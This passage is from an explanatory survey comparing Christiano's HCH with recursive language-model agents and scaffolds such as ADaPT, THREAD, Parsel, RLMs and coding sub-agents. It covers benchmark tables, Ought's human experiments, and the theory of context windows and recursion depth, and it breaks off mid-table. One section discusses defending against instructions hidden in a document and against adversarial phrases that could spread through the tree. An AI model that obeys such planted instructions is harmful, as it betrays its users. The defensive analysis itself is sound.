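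This is close to Vaniver's description of a sensible Hugh, who splits a question only when he can't answer it himself. But Hugh can often see from the question that he needs help, whereas this agent splits a task only after failing at it. The failed attempts use extra calls, though on average the agent made about as many calls as two baselines that retry the whole task.

Prasad and colleagues compared splitting tasks as needed with writing one detailed plan at the start and never revising it. With GPT-3.5, splitting as needed raised the success rate by 28.3 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, 27 points on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and 25 points on TextCraft, where the agent makes Minecraft items from their ingredients. On WebShop, the success rate was 17 percent with the fixed plan and 32 percent with no plan.

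A model also wrote the fixed plans, so these gains show the value of waiting to split a task and of splitting it further when a step proves too hard, but not whether a model splits tasks better than a developer would.

The method also depends on the model recognising its own failures. In a game, the agent gets feedback after every action, and Prasad and colleagues found that the model's judgments of its own success closely matched the true results. They suggest that using the method for question answering could require better self-evaluation. An agent pricing the train from Lyon would find €150 for one seat and report success, so the task would not be split.

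### Starting a child in the middle of a text

*THREAD* (Schroeder, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) also lets the model decide when to ask a subquestion. The model writes a line describing what it needs, then a special marker. The scaffold pauses this parent run and starts a child run of the same model, whose context is a set of worked examples plus the last line the parent wrote. The child finishes by printing a result, which the scaffold adds to the parent's text, and the parent continues from there. Children can start their own children. The recursive model of Yang and colleagues, described earlier, makes calls in much the same way but was trained to do so.

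One of their test questions is whether the asthma rate rose faster in Boston or in Los Angeles between 2015 and 2021. A run could start with a subquestion about Boston and then word the one about Los Angeles to match the form of the Boston figures, which a plan written in advance doesn't allow.

The table shows success rates in percent with GPT-3.5. ReAct is a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, without splitting the task.

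| Study | Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | ReAct | 43.3 | 32 | 19 |
| Prasad and colleagues | One fixed plan | 43.3 | 17 | 27 |
| Prasad and colleagues | ADaPT | 71.6 | 44 | 52 |
| Schroeder and colleagues | ReAct | 53.7 | 37 | 20.5 |
| Schroeder and colleagues | ADaPT | 82.1 | 44 | 52.5 |
| Schroeder and colleagues | THREAD | 95.5 | 49 | 93.5 |

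THREAD beat ADaPT on all three tests, most clearly on TextCraft. The gap was often wider with small models. On ALFWorld, CodeLlama-7b succeeded 91 percent of the time with THREAD and 35.1 percent with ADaPT. The study has no fixed-plan baseline on these tests, so THREAD's gain over a fixed plan can only be inferred from the comparison with ADaPT.

In THREAD, the model infers when to start a child from worked examples of successful splits at several depths, since the scaffold has no rule for this. The developers wrote separate examples for each benchmark, and on ALFWorld for each of the six task types. When Schroeder and colleagues used one general set of examples for all six types, GPT-3.5 still scored 95.5 percent, but CodeLlama-7b fell from 91 to 61.9 percent and Llama-3-8b from 71.6 to 49.3 percent. A good part of the small models' apparent skill at splitting therefore came from developers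 showing them how to split each type of task.

*ReDel* (2024) is a toolkit for building and studying agents that delegate recursively. Developers define the tools their agents can use, and ReDel logs each run as a series of events that they can explore in a web interface. The release includes full logs from three benchmarks. ICE provides similar traces for recipes, but someone reading those already knows which functions to expect, whereas a log may be the first place anyone sees the subtasks a model has chosen.

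### A tree of functions

*Parsel* (2022) applies decomposition to writing code. A model writes a program one token at a time, and each new token is another chance to break it, so long programs are especially hard to get right. The method has three steps:

1. A model splits the task into functions and describes each one in ordinary language.
2. For each description, a model writes several versions of the code.
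3. An ordinary program combines the versions and tests the combinations until it finds one that meets the task's constraints.

Suppose a task needs three functions, and the model writes each one correctly half the time. With one attempt at each, the program works 12.5 percent of the time. With eight attempts at each, the chance that every function has at least one correct version is about 99 percent. The 24 versions can be combined into 512 programs, which a computer can test quickly. *Parsel* reduces the work further by testing functions in the smallest groups it can check.

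In the terms used earlier, the functions are AND branches and the alternative versions of each function are OR branches. The extra versions make up for the main weakness of AND branching, that one bad part spoils the whole. Choosing among them requires a reliable test, which is often available for code but not for holiday advice.

Here the model splits every task at the start, even when it could have written the program in one go. Each coding run receives a description and returns code. The plan is as fixed as the one that did badly in WebShop. But when a test fails, the program tries another combination, so mistakes in the code are easier to fix than mistakes in the split.

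### Sub-agents in coding tools

Coding tools now offer delegation as a standard feature. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* describes sub-agents as separate agents that the main agent can start for focused subtasks. Their work stays out of the main agent's context, and several can run at once.

Users partly decide when to split a task. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* advises them to steer the model towards sub-agents when a task involves exploring ten or more files or has at least three independent pieces. These numbers are rules of thumb, not measured thresholds. The guide also suggests having a sub-agent without the parent's context check finished code, because someone familiar with the code may overlook its problems.

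Sub-agents can start with different tools and instructions. In Anthropic's Claude Code, each built-in sub-agent inherits the permission rules of its parent's conversation, and most have fewer tools than the parent. Explore and Plan start without the project's standing instructions, which keeps them fast and cheap, while the other built-in sub-agents load those instructions.

The number of levels allowed is less clear. A post on an independent site, claudefa.st's *nested subagents*, reports that version 2.1.172 of Claude Code let sub-agents start other sub-agents, while Anthropic's documentation still gave a depth limit of 1. It notes that the same release fixed a bug that could occur only if a sub-agent had started another agent. This is good evidence that the release allowed a recursion depth of at least 2.

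OpenClaw, another agent program, has a configurable maximum depth. Agents at that depth lose the tools for starting other agents, so they have to work alone, like the bottom level of HCHₙ. By default, each agent can have five active children, so a depth limit of 2 allows up to 30 sub-agents at once, five below the root and 25 below those.

### GPT-5.2 with and without a developer's hints

None of these results directly compares a model's own splits with a developer's advice. The closest is a test by Zhang and colleagues of GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-Mini, a benchmark in five fields where each problem consists of subproblems that depend on one another. They ran the model alone and as an RLM of depth 1, with and without written hints on how to decompose the problems. The scores are the percentage of problems solved.

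| System | Overall | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, with hints | 28.6 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| RLM, own split | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| RLM, with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

When the RLM itself chose how to split the problems, it beat the plain model by 11.9 points overall, and the hints added another 15. But without hints, it solved 5.6 percent of the maths problems and 11 percent of the computer science problems, far fewer than the plain model did.

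A possible reason appears in the hints, which open with "Orchestrate; don't solve" and include a warning that models which try to reason harder inside the REPL score about zero. They instruct the root to stop if it notices it is writing code that does mathematics, and to start again if it has used more than two turns and made fewer than three sub-calls. Their writer had probably seen the root try to solve everything itself. In logic and chess, this can work, because a short program can search through the possibilities. Some of the unaided RLM's gains there may therefore come from running code rather than from splitting the problem. The experiment can't separate the two because it doesn't include an RLM without sub-calls.

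The hints contain no solution or split for any particular problem. They describe a procedure that the root can follow in all five fields:

1. Ask a sub-call to list the subproblems, and which of them depend on which, without solving anything.
2. Send out every subproblem whose inputs are ready, with those inputs copied into the question.
3. Check each answer, for example by asking a second time in different words, before anything else uses it.
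4. Store the checked answers, and build the final answer from them.

GPT-5.2 could do each of these things when told to, so its poor maths score as an unaided RLM was mostly a failure to choose a good strategy. The first hint makes the root ask how to approach a question before trying to answer it. In Christiano's comparison of the adult with the four-year-old, knowing to do this is the adult's advantage.

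Even so, the results provide little evidence about whether GPT-5.2 can invent good subquestions. The benchmark's problems already contain their subproblems, and the planner receives hints to copy each one word for word, so it mostly has to find an existing structure. The question from the family in Lyon has no such structure, so a root answering it would have to think of fuel, tolls and hotels itself.

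Part of the hinted RLM's gain may also come from checking answers twice, which any program could do. GPT-5.2 got the best maths score in the table, 37 percent, working alone with hints. Those hints, which left out the instructions on sub-calls, helped in maths but lowered its scores everywhere else, with logic falling from 53.6 to 19.1 percent. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model gets confused when it follows such a plan in a single text, with nothing to keep the subproblems apart. If so, a good decomposition can be worse than none when the model can't work on each subproblem in a separate context.

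GPT-5.2 is no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones may need less prompting to delegate.

### Worked examples in the prompt

The same team found that smaller changes, such as which worked examples the instructions include, also affect how a model splits a task. They ran GPT-5 as an RLM on OOLONG, varied the examples, and classified the first split each run attempted. Including examples of other RLM runs greatly improved both the first split and the final score, even when the examples had nothing to do with the task. Runs often recovered from a bad first split, but runs with a good first split tended to end well.

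Changing the examples improved both the first splits and the scores. Easier questions in the runs with good first splits wouldn't explain that. It seems more likely that the model already knew how to split such a task and that the examples made it do so more often.

The instructions can also suggest how to split the task. The standard prompt for GPT-5 gives an example of cutting a text into pieces, and it suggests storing the answers about each piece and giving them all to one more call for the final answer. In one CodeQA run, GPT-5 had to choose the true statement about a codebase of 900,000 tokens. It divided the code into parts, had sub-calls look for clues in each, and passed the clues to a last sub-call, which chose the right statement. Nothing forced GPT-5 to split the task this way, but it followed the prompt's suggestion almost exactly.

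The difference between a developer's split and a model's own is therefore a matter of degree. A recipe fixes every step, while LongCoT-Mini's hints fix a procedure for finding them. THREAD's examples show how to split similar tasks, and the RLM's standard prompt offers a general pattern. A model given no advice would come closest to choosing freely, but none of these studies reports a system that does well without advice.

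### How chosen splits go wrong

A model can leave out information that the child needs. Schroeder and colleagues list this as a limitation of THREAD, where a child receives only the last line of its parent's text. They partly fix it by letting the parent define variables, which the scaffold fills in before the child starts. For example, a root could store "two adults and two children" as the variable "group" and pass on the question of what the train costs for the group. The child would then have the number of travellers and wouldn't give the fare for just one person. Variables helped GPT-3.5 a little and Llama-3-8b more, but they work only if the parent identifies the number of travellers as relevant.

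LongCoT-Mini's hints are blunter and forbid the planner from paraphrasing or simplifying a subproblem. Copying is safe when the original wording contains everything needed, but the Lyon question doesn't mention train fares, so the root would have to write a subquestion about them itself.

Information can also get lost when a child replies to its parent. In THREAD, a child can fail without directly disturbing the rest of the tree, but the parent may not learn enough about the failure to correct it. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), the parent can choose the form of the reply, requesting a number or a list instead of prose so that its code can use the result directly. In the train fare example, a structured reply with a price and a number of passengers would expose the mistake that a single number would hide.

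Subquestions may overlap. For example, if a Minecraft item requires the same ingredient in two places, two children may each work out how to get it. This wastes calls, and the parent has to detect any difference between their answers. In the hinted RLM, the root stores each checked answer and reuses it, but sub-calls can't access the store.

Circular subquestions are harder to handle, because isolated nodes can keep calling each other until they hit the depth limit. LongCoT-Mini's hints have the planner list such cycles at the start. The root then guesses a value for one subproblem, works through the others, and checks whether the result fits. If it doesn't, the root uses a sub-call to find a better guess. This works only because one node has access to the whole loop. Even then, more than one guess may be consistent, a problem Christiano acknowledged in HCH.

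Models also delegate too much. Qwen3-Coder made about 500 sub-calls on average in its correct OOLONG runs, while GPT-5 typically made around ten on a simple task. In one run, Qwen3-Coder first wrote a function that made a separate call for each line. In the warning they added to its prompt, Zhang and colleagues tell it to put about 200,000 characters in each call. Qwen3-Coder's average comes from runs that got the answer right, so a high count isn't always a sign of trouble, but the smaller Qwen3-8B tended to make more sub-calls when it got the answer wrong.

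Limits on depth and on the number of children reduce computation, but they don't improve the subquestions. Gandhi and colleagues point out that most recursive systems, including ADaPT and ReDel, add a scaffold to a model that wasn't trained to decide when to delegate, how to word a subtask or how to combine the results. They train a model to do these things, partly by rewarding a parent when its children succeed.

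### Foreseeable splits and flexible ones

A developer who writes the steps knows beforehand that every run will contain them, and can measure how often each one goes wrong. In Ought's placebo task, for example, the developers could find the step that caused the errors and replace it. When a model chooses the steps, two runs on the same question may share none, so there may be no single step whose error rate can be measured. Zhang and colleagues had to sort the first splits into types before they could compare them.

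The recursive recipe in Ought's Primer also has a known maximum cost, while a recursive language model's cost depends on what its root model does. But a recursive language model can handle questions that no developer anticipated, which Ought's recipe for reading medical trials can't do.

A program is closer to HCH in structure when the model chooses the subquestions, because in HCH each node chooses its own. But that choice matters in HCH because it expresses Hugh's judgment. If the model was trained mainly to get correct answers, subquestions written by a careful person may contain more human judgment than ones the model picks. For Ought's placebo recipe, the developers copied how they themselves read medical papers. So a program can move towards HCH by the third criterion and away from it by the fifth, which concerns whether the answerer imitates a person.

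As a compromise, the model can write the whole split before any other work begins. *Parsel* produces a list of functions this way, and the hinted RLM produces a list of subproblems. A person could read either list and object before the program acts on it. In THREAD, by contrast, the later subtasks don't exist until the earlier ones have finished. ADaPT's planner writes several subtasks at once, but it splits one further only after the executor has failed at it.

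If the root in Lyon had to show its three questions before sending them, a reader might notice that the one about the train doesn't mention how many people are travelling. But a plan approved at the start is hard to change. If the driving copy reported that snow had closed the road through the Pyrenees, the root would need to ask about another route, and nobody would have reviewed that question.

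## Context windows as the counterpart of limited thinking time

A person at a node of an HCH tree has limited time to think, and a language model at a node can read only a limited amount of text. Both limits are reasons to split a hard question into smaller ones. Between 2018 and 2020, Ought ran experiments in which people worked under limits like these. In 2026, Yang and colleagues analysed the limit on text mathematically and tested it on small networks.

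### An hour of thought and a window of text

Christiano's definition of HCH sets no time limit. In a comment on Christiano's post, Rafael Harth considers an HCH in which each person gets an hour. He thinks it is unclear whether any person's tree would then answer questions at a superhuman level, because that depends on whether some version of factored cognition is true.

An hour has to cover both reading and thinking. Someone who reads 250 words a minute can read 15,000 words in an hour, or about 20,000 tokens, but has no time left to think. If a question comes with a 60,000-word report, four people would each spend their whole hour reading a quarter of it.

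Each person in such a tree thinks only briefly, although the total thinking time can be large. In Ought's thought experiment, described earlier, the 100 fast copies add 25 hours of work in 15-minute pieces. Ought's example is a question about supersymmetry, a theory in particle physics, which someone who has never studied the field can't answer alone in 15 minutes. The copies help only if they can also divide up the work of learning the physics.

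A context window limits a model much as a short thinking time limits the human in HCH. The question, the source material and the model's written reasoning must all fit in the window, so a model that fills it with documents has no room left to reason.

### Keeping messages small

The limit on each node also limits the length of messages between nodes, since a person can't use a message he doesn't have time to read. In most of Ought's early examples, questions and answers were a sentence or two long. Ought expected short messages to be easier for a machine to learn from and harder to exploit, but guessed that the best length was at least slightly longer than that.

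Christiano gave a security reason for keeping messages small. Suppose some phrase makes Hugh behave badly when he reads it, and nobody knows which phrase it is. If each copy of Hugh handles only a word or two and passes pointers to the rest, an attacker can't simply put the phrase in the question. The attacker has to get the copies to produce it themselves, and the copies can make that harder by varying their wording at random.

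Small messages give less protection against an argument that would mislead anyone who follows it, because someone still has to judge the argument. Christiano hoped that copies could judge each step separately. He later added that this method can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

The same idea applies to language models. If someone hides instructions on one page of a long document, only the node that reads that page sees them. The instructions reach the root only if that node's answer passes them on.

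### Ten minutes each

Ought tested strict time limits in a game called Relay, which it ran from September to November 2018. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that are solved by writing short programs. Each programmer spent ten minutes on a problem, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work. The handoffs ended when someone computed the correct answer.

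The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes, or about seven turns, per problem. Ought estimated that one player working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes for each.

The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for almost seven hours without solving their problem. One wrong line of code stayed in the program to the end, probably because nobody could understand and check such a long program in ten minutes. On another problem, 13 attempts came within about 0.00000001 of the right answer.

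Players did best when the notes gave them a clear next step. For example, one problem needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Other players opened ten pages of notes with no obvious next step and spent their whole turn reading.

The results don't show how much slower a relay is than one person. Ought didn't run a controlled comparison, the players were new to the method, and few chains were long. Ought (2018) described its experiments at the time as exploratory and "not aimed at providing substantial evidence".

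Relay is a chain of people, so it resembles a compaction agent more than HCH. Each new player continues from earlier players' notes, much as the agent continues from its own summary. Ought's other experiment, Mosaic, was closer to HCH because users split a question into a tree of subquestions and each saw only their own part.

### Judging one step of an argument

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) limited what people could see instead of how long they had. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, with subclaims, each supported by a few quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine the argument.

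Other people judged the argument without reading the review. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotes. At least four people judged each step, and the argument passed only if every step did. The table shows how well this method separated true claims from false ones in 49 arguments.

| What the judges saw | Accuracy | Share of passed claims that were true | Share of true claims that passed |
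|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 100% | 8% |
| The claim with quotes | 65% | 82% | 36% |
| Subclaims, and quotes for each | 69% | 91% | 42% |

These figures overstate the method's accuracy because Ought chose two settings after seeing the results, separately for each row. The settings were how to combine the judges' estimates and how high the combined estimate had to be to accept a claim. With three other settings, accuracy on the full arguments was 67, 59 and 55 percent, while rejecting every claim would have scored 51 percent. Ought doesn't claim that adding subclaims made a significant difference.

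One mistake involved the false claim that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotes made this plausible by calling the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, and the review mentions that one of them is a college graduate. But the evidence was spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and the second expert could not easily find a 200-character quote that corrected this impression.

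In one setting, nine false claims passed, and in eight cases the judges did not notice that evidence was missing. The second expert could answer only with quotes, and so could not point out that something was missing. Twelve true claims failed, half of them at least partly because the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a paragraph about a character's bad day can make it clear that the reviewer likes a film without any sentence stating it.

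### A stack of frames

Yang and colleagues define the model's limit exactly in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*. In their call/return model, described earlier, each call puts a new text, called a frame, on top of a stack. The language model reads only the top frame, and each return removes that frame.

For a stack S with frames s₁ to sₖ, and |s| for the number of tokens in a frame, they define:

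Global space: GS(S) = |s₁| + |s₂| + … + |sₖ|

Local space: LS(S) = the largest of |s₁|, |s₂|, …, |sₖ|

Suppose the root run in the Lyon example has written 300 tokens, the run on driving 200 and the run on fuel 150. Global space is 650 tokens and local space is 300. When the run on fuel returns €180, its frame disappears and the driving frame grows by a few tokens.

Local space corresponds to Hugh's hour because it must fit within what one node can handle. Global space also includes the paused frames, which correspond to copies of Hugh whose hour is paused while they wait. The scaffold can store these frames outside the model, so global space mainly requires storage. It doesn't measure the total work in the tree, because it excludes finished frames.

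### What the root has to read

With GPT-5's context window, the root of a recursive language model can take at most 136 turns of 2,000 tokens each. If the code in each turn made 100 calls and each call read 24,000 tokens, the run would make 13,600 calls, which would read about 326 million tokens in total. The root's window could hold only one token for every 1,200 that its calls read.

In a smaller example, a document has 220,000 tokens and each node, including the root, can read 24,000. Reserving 2,000 tokens for the subquestion and answer leaves 22,000 for the text, so ten nodes can cover the document. If each answers in 500 tokens, the root reads 5,000 tokens of answers, 1/44 of the document's length. If the calls run one after another, global space stays below about 31,000 tokens, while a single context holding everything would need more than 220,000.

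The root can't copy the ten pieces into its calls because it can't read the document. Yang and colleagues point out that recursion doesn't shorten the input that a call must read. Something outside the model has to hold the document and pass on the pieces. For OpenAI's summaries of novels, this was the code that cut up the novels, and in a recursive language model it is a variable.

The ten nodes can also miss anything that depends on two distant passages, such as a deadline on page 10 that page 300 changes. To make sure that each pair of passages is read together by at least one node, one could cut the document into 20 pieces of 11,000 tokens and give each pair of pieces to a node. That takes 190 nodes, which read 4.18 million tokens in total, or 19 times the length of the document. Their answers come to 95,000 tokens, too many for the root, so five more nodes have to condense them first.

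### Where the parallel fails

Hugh's hour ends at a definite moment, but a model's work can get worse long before its window is full. On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 scored close to zero on prompts that filled about an eighth of its window, though this may be partly because it had to write very long answers. Kimi K2, by contrast, did well on texts of up to 65,000 tokens. The useful size of a window depends on the task and the model, so developers have to measure it.

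A scaffold can also reuse a context window by replacing 200,000 tokens with a 2,000-token summary and letting the model continue, as often as necessary. Hugh can't reuse his hour, so the closest he can come is to send his notes to a new copy and ask it to continue, as the players did in Relay. In both cases, anything left out of the summary or notes isn't available to the next run.

Context windows have grown, while the hour Hugh gets in HCH has stayed the same since 2016. GPT-3 could read 2,048 tokens when OpenAI used it to summarise books in 2021, and GPT-5 can read about 272,000. An average book in that project had about 120,000 tokens, which is 59 times GPT-3's window but less than half of GPT-5's. The length of a book was a good reason to split the task into a tree of calls in 2021, but it is a much weaker one now.

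Every copy of Hugh also has all of Hugh's memories. If Hugh were the father of the family in Lyon, each copy would know that four people were travelling, and the one asked about the train would probably price four seats without being told. Isolation hides from a copy only what has happened in the tree since the first Hugh received the question. It hides more from a model, which has a great deal of general knowledge from its training but usually knows nothing about this family beyond what is in its window.

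### Isolated and full contexts compared

A model might learn better if it sees less, even when the full text would fit in its context window. To test this, Yang and colleagues trained six-layer networks on nested arithmetic like the earlier add-and-square example, where answers keep only the last digit. One network saw the complete text of each computation, including all calls and returns, while the other trained on the same computations but saw only the top frame at each step.

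On new expressions of the same kind as the training examples, the isolated network reached high accuracy with fewer examples, but the full-text network ended up about as accurate.

They differed on longer computations. Yang and colleagues trained both on texts of up to 595 tokens and tested them on longer ones. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

| Length of the full text, as a multiple of 595 tokens | Isolated frames | Full text |
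|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 99.6 to 100 | 99.6 to 100 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6 | 14.2 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6 | 10.6 |
| 2.5 to 3 | 95.7 | 6.2 |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4 | 10.1 |
| Over 5 | 76.4 | 9.7 |

Guessing a digit at random would score about 10 percent, so the full-text network was close to guessing on texts twice as long as those it had trained on. The isolated network's accuracy dropped clearly only on the longest texts, which also contained some frames longer than any it had trained on. In a separate test with more deeply nested calls, the full-text network got steadily worse while the isolated one stayed accurate.

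Length alone might explain part of this, since the full-text network had never trained on a text of 800 tokens, while the isolated network mostly received frames of familiar length. The test therefore doesn't show whether the full-text network had learned a wrong rule or couldn't handle longer texts.

### The shortcut argument

To explain the result, Yang and colleagues assume that a network learns the shortest rule that fits its training examples, measured in the bits needed to describe it. Let x be the full text so far and Π(x) the top frame. In these tasks, the correct next token depends only on the frame, so it is g(Π(x)) for some rule g.

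If a rule of k bits fits n random examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new examples of the same kind is at most (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. With a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.7 percent. Ignoring everything outside the top frame makes the rule longer by roughly a constant factor. If the length doubled, the limit would be 1.4 percent, so seeing more adds little to the limit on examples of the same kind.

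The limit doesn't apply to unfamiliar frames. Suppose the full-text network finds a rule r that fits the examples and is shorter than any rule that fits them by reading only frames. If r gave the same answers from each training frame alone as from the full text, it would itself be a rule that fits the examples by reading only frames, and it would be shorter than the shortest such rule, which is impossible. So r must answer at least one training frame correctly inside the full text and wrongly when given the frame alone.

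To check whether networks learn such rules, Yang and colleagues planted six cues in the training data. Each agreed with the correct answer during training and was visible only in the full text. In the tests, they broke the link between the cue and the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in those tests and how often the full-text network gave the answer the cue suggested.

| Planted cue | Isolated frames | Full text | Full-text answers that followed the cue |
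|---|---|---|---|
| A value returned deep in the computation | 87.3 | 7.0 | 92.7 |
| A hidden intermediate value | 86.0 | 0.3 | 99.3 |
| A long-range aggregate of returned values | 95.7 | 10.3 | 88.0 |
| An aggregate of values near the answer | 99.7 | 1.0 | 79.7 |
| An aggregate weighted by position | 97.0 | 14.7 | 69.7 |
| Whether the answer is at an even or odd position | 99.7 | 9.7 | 90.3 |

While the cues still worked, the full-text network scored at least 99.7 percent on all six. The isolated network matched that on five and scored 90.3 percent on the hidden intermediate value, probably because it couldn't use the cue and had to do the calculation.

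This is stronger evidence for the shortcut explanation than the test on longer texts, because the wrong answers followed a known cue. But the researchers planted the cues, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training data contains such cues. The networks were also small and trained from scratch on one kind of problem, and a large model that has learned from billions of ordinary texts may behave differently. Yang, Li and colleagues suggest in *How Recursive Language Models Generalize* that agents may also need limits on what they see to reason reliably, but starting a model with a fresh window won't remove shortcuts it learned earlier.

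### When the frame leaves something out

In the basic version of the call/return model, a node can lose context in both directions. The child doesn't receive the original question, and the parent keeps the child's answer but not the subquestion. This is harmless in arithmetic, where the answer replaces the expression. In the travel example, the root would receive "€150" without being told that it was for the train.

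Yang and colleagues describe two variants that restore some of this. One shows the original question to every child, and the other leaves the subquestion in the parent's frame. Both have drawbacks. Showing a 1,000-token question to ten children adds 10,000 tokens of reading, and if the original question is a long document, the children again have to read all of it. Anything added to a child's frame could also become a cue for a shortcut.

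The mathematical argument for isolation assumes that the correct answer depends only on the frame. In Ought's film reviews that assumption often failed, because the meaning of a quote depended on the rest of the review. Yang and colleagues prove that an isolated model which answers a frame correctly in training will answer it correctly wherever it appears, but this is useful only if the frame has the same correct answer everywhere. Suppose a family of four and a woman travelling alone both want to get to Madrid, and each root passes down only the question "What does it cost to take the train from Lyon to Madrid?" The two frames are identical, so an isolated node cannot give each of them the total they need.

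## How deep the trees go, and what depth buys

HCH has no bottom level, while most programs that call themselves stop after one or two levels. Recursive language models have a default recursion depth of 1. Ought's example recipe goes to depth 2, and OpenAI's tree for summarising a novel usually went to depth 3. A few agents trained to delegate go ten levels deep.

### Where the recursion stops

The definition of HCH can have more than one solution, and cousin_it worried in the comments under Christiano's post that an approximation might settle on a bad one.

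A tree with a depth limit avoids this problem because it has a base case, the bottom level, where Hugh answers alone. Answers at every other level depend only on answers from the level below, so no answer depends on itself.

Suppose Hugh responds to a certain question by passing it unchanged to a copy of himself and repeating the reply. If the depth is unlimited, any answer is consistent with the definition of HCH. With a base case, the copy at the bottom answers alone, perhaps with "yes", and every level above repeats that answer. The base case therefore determines which of the consistent answers is returned, but that answer is only what Hugh would have given without help.

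A depth limit makes the answer well-defined, but the answer can still change with the depth chosen. If Hugh always gives the opposite of the machine's answer, trees of depth 4 and 5 disagree, and a developer who runs only one of them won't find out. The limit can also force the bottom nodes to answer questions that a sensible Hugh would split into subquestions.

Richard Kennaway raised a different doubt in the same comments. If Hugh asks only "smaller" questions, so that the recursion must end, the machine gives the answer Hugh would have reached alone, only faster. This may be true of a person with unlimited time and paper, but a language model has a limited context window.

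### What depth adds in theory

Yang and colleagues prove that depth lets a model with a limited window solve more problems. They consider yes-or-no problems whose input has n tokens, and limit each run's context to S tokens, the local space from the previous section. S is at least n, so every run can read the whole input.

Write RM(S, D) for the problems that some recursive model can solve with local space S and at most D levels of calls below the root. TIME(T) is the set of problems that an ordinary computer program can solve in T steps. SPACE(S) is the set that a program can solve with S cells of memory, however long it takes. The sign ⊆ means that every problem on the left is also on the right, and O(S) means at most a constant multiple of S. The results are:

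- **No calls:** TIME(O(S)) ⊆ RM(O(S), 0) ⊆ TIME(Õ(S²)), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors.
- **A constant number of levels:** SPACE(S) ⊆ RM(O(S), O(1)).
- **Unlimited levels:** TIME(exp(O(S))) ⊆ RM(O(S), ∞).

A chain of thought in a window of S tokens has room for only about S steps of work. A model with a few levels of calls can work for much longer, but everything it needs to remember must fit in a few windows. With unlimited depth, it can run computations whose length is exponential in S.

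A model that repeatedly summarises its own context can also solve every problem in SPACE(S), and Yang and colleagues prove that no method confined to a single context can do better. Recursion to a constant depth does no better either, because a program gets much more memory only if its stack grows with the problem. A program three levels deep, for example, has at most four frames of S tokens each, which would all fit in one context four times as long.

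If S grows as a fixed power of n, constant depth gives PSPACE, the class in Hubinger's first result on weak HCH. Unlimited depth gives every problem solvable in exponential time, the class in his later result. Most researchers believe this class is larger than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it. More elaborate scaffolds can't solve more problems than the simple call/return model can, given the same limits on local space and depth and tools that are not too powerful.

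It would follow that a program of depth 1 has no advantage over summarising, and Yang and colleagues describe earlier shallow systems, including recursive language models, this way. The claim is about what a program could compute if it made no mistakes and each run could read the whole input. Zhang and colleagues designed their system for prompts that strain or exceed the window. With GPT-5, it scored 56 percent on OOLONG at depth 1, compared with 46 percent for the compaction agent. The gap suggests that systems with equal power in theory can score differently in practice, though the two used different small models for the routine work.

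### How the proof works, and what it costs

In the main proof, the recursive model imitates a Turing machine, a simplified computer with a long tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a short table of rules. After a million steps, the machine may have written a million symbols on its tape, too many to fit in a small context window. Each frame answers a small question about the machine's past, such as what state it was in after step t, where its head was, or what cell p contained, so no frame has to store the tape.

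To find out what cell p contained after step t, a frame does the following:

1. It asks where the head was after step t − 1.
2. If the head was at some other cell, cell p can't have changed. The frame asks what it contained after step t − 1 and returns that.
3. If the head was at cell p, the frame asks for the machine's state and the symbol under the head after step t − 1. It looks up the rule for that combination and returns the symbol that the rule writes.

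Questions about step 0 need no further calls, because the input gives the answers.

Each frame holds only the input, the numbers t and p, and a few short replies. A thousand has 10 digits in binary and a million has 20, so a frame hardly grows when the computation becomes a thousand times longer. A small window is therefore enough for an exponentially long computation.

Each question about step t leads to questions about step t − 1, so a computation of T steps can need a stack about T levels deep. The same questions also recur many times across frames. Yang and colleagues derive a bound on the number of calls that grows as 4ᵀ, which is a number of about 600 digits for a computation of only 1,000 steps.

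Storing earlier answers outside the model would greatly reduce the work, because the program would answer each question only once. The basic recursive model doesn't do this. Vaniver noticed the same repetition in HCH, where copies of Hugh in different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times. Weak HCH has no way to avoid this, but in strong HCH the copies could keep their results in the shared memory.

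Shallow recursion is less powerful but wastes fewer tokens. With a constant number of levels, the model writes a number of tokens proportional to the length of the computation it imitates.

The theorem therefore removes the size of the window as an obstacle. It shows that some network could do the work if it followed the procedure perfectly, but not that training would produce such a network or that running it would be practical.

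### Satisfiability puzzles and Go

Yang and colleagues also trained two models to recurse. For the satisfiability puzzles described earlier, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on records of a standard backtracking search. Each call fixes one more variable, such as whether Alice joins the project, so a tree can't have more levels than the puzzle has variables. The training puzzles had at most 15 variables.

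Easy puzzles had 4 to 19 conditions, medium ones 20 to 30, and hard ones 31 to 50. The model trained only on easy and medium puzzles. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The recursive model's results are from 100 test puzzles at each level.

| System | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 |
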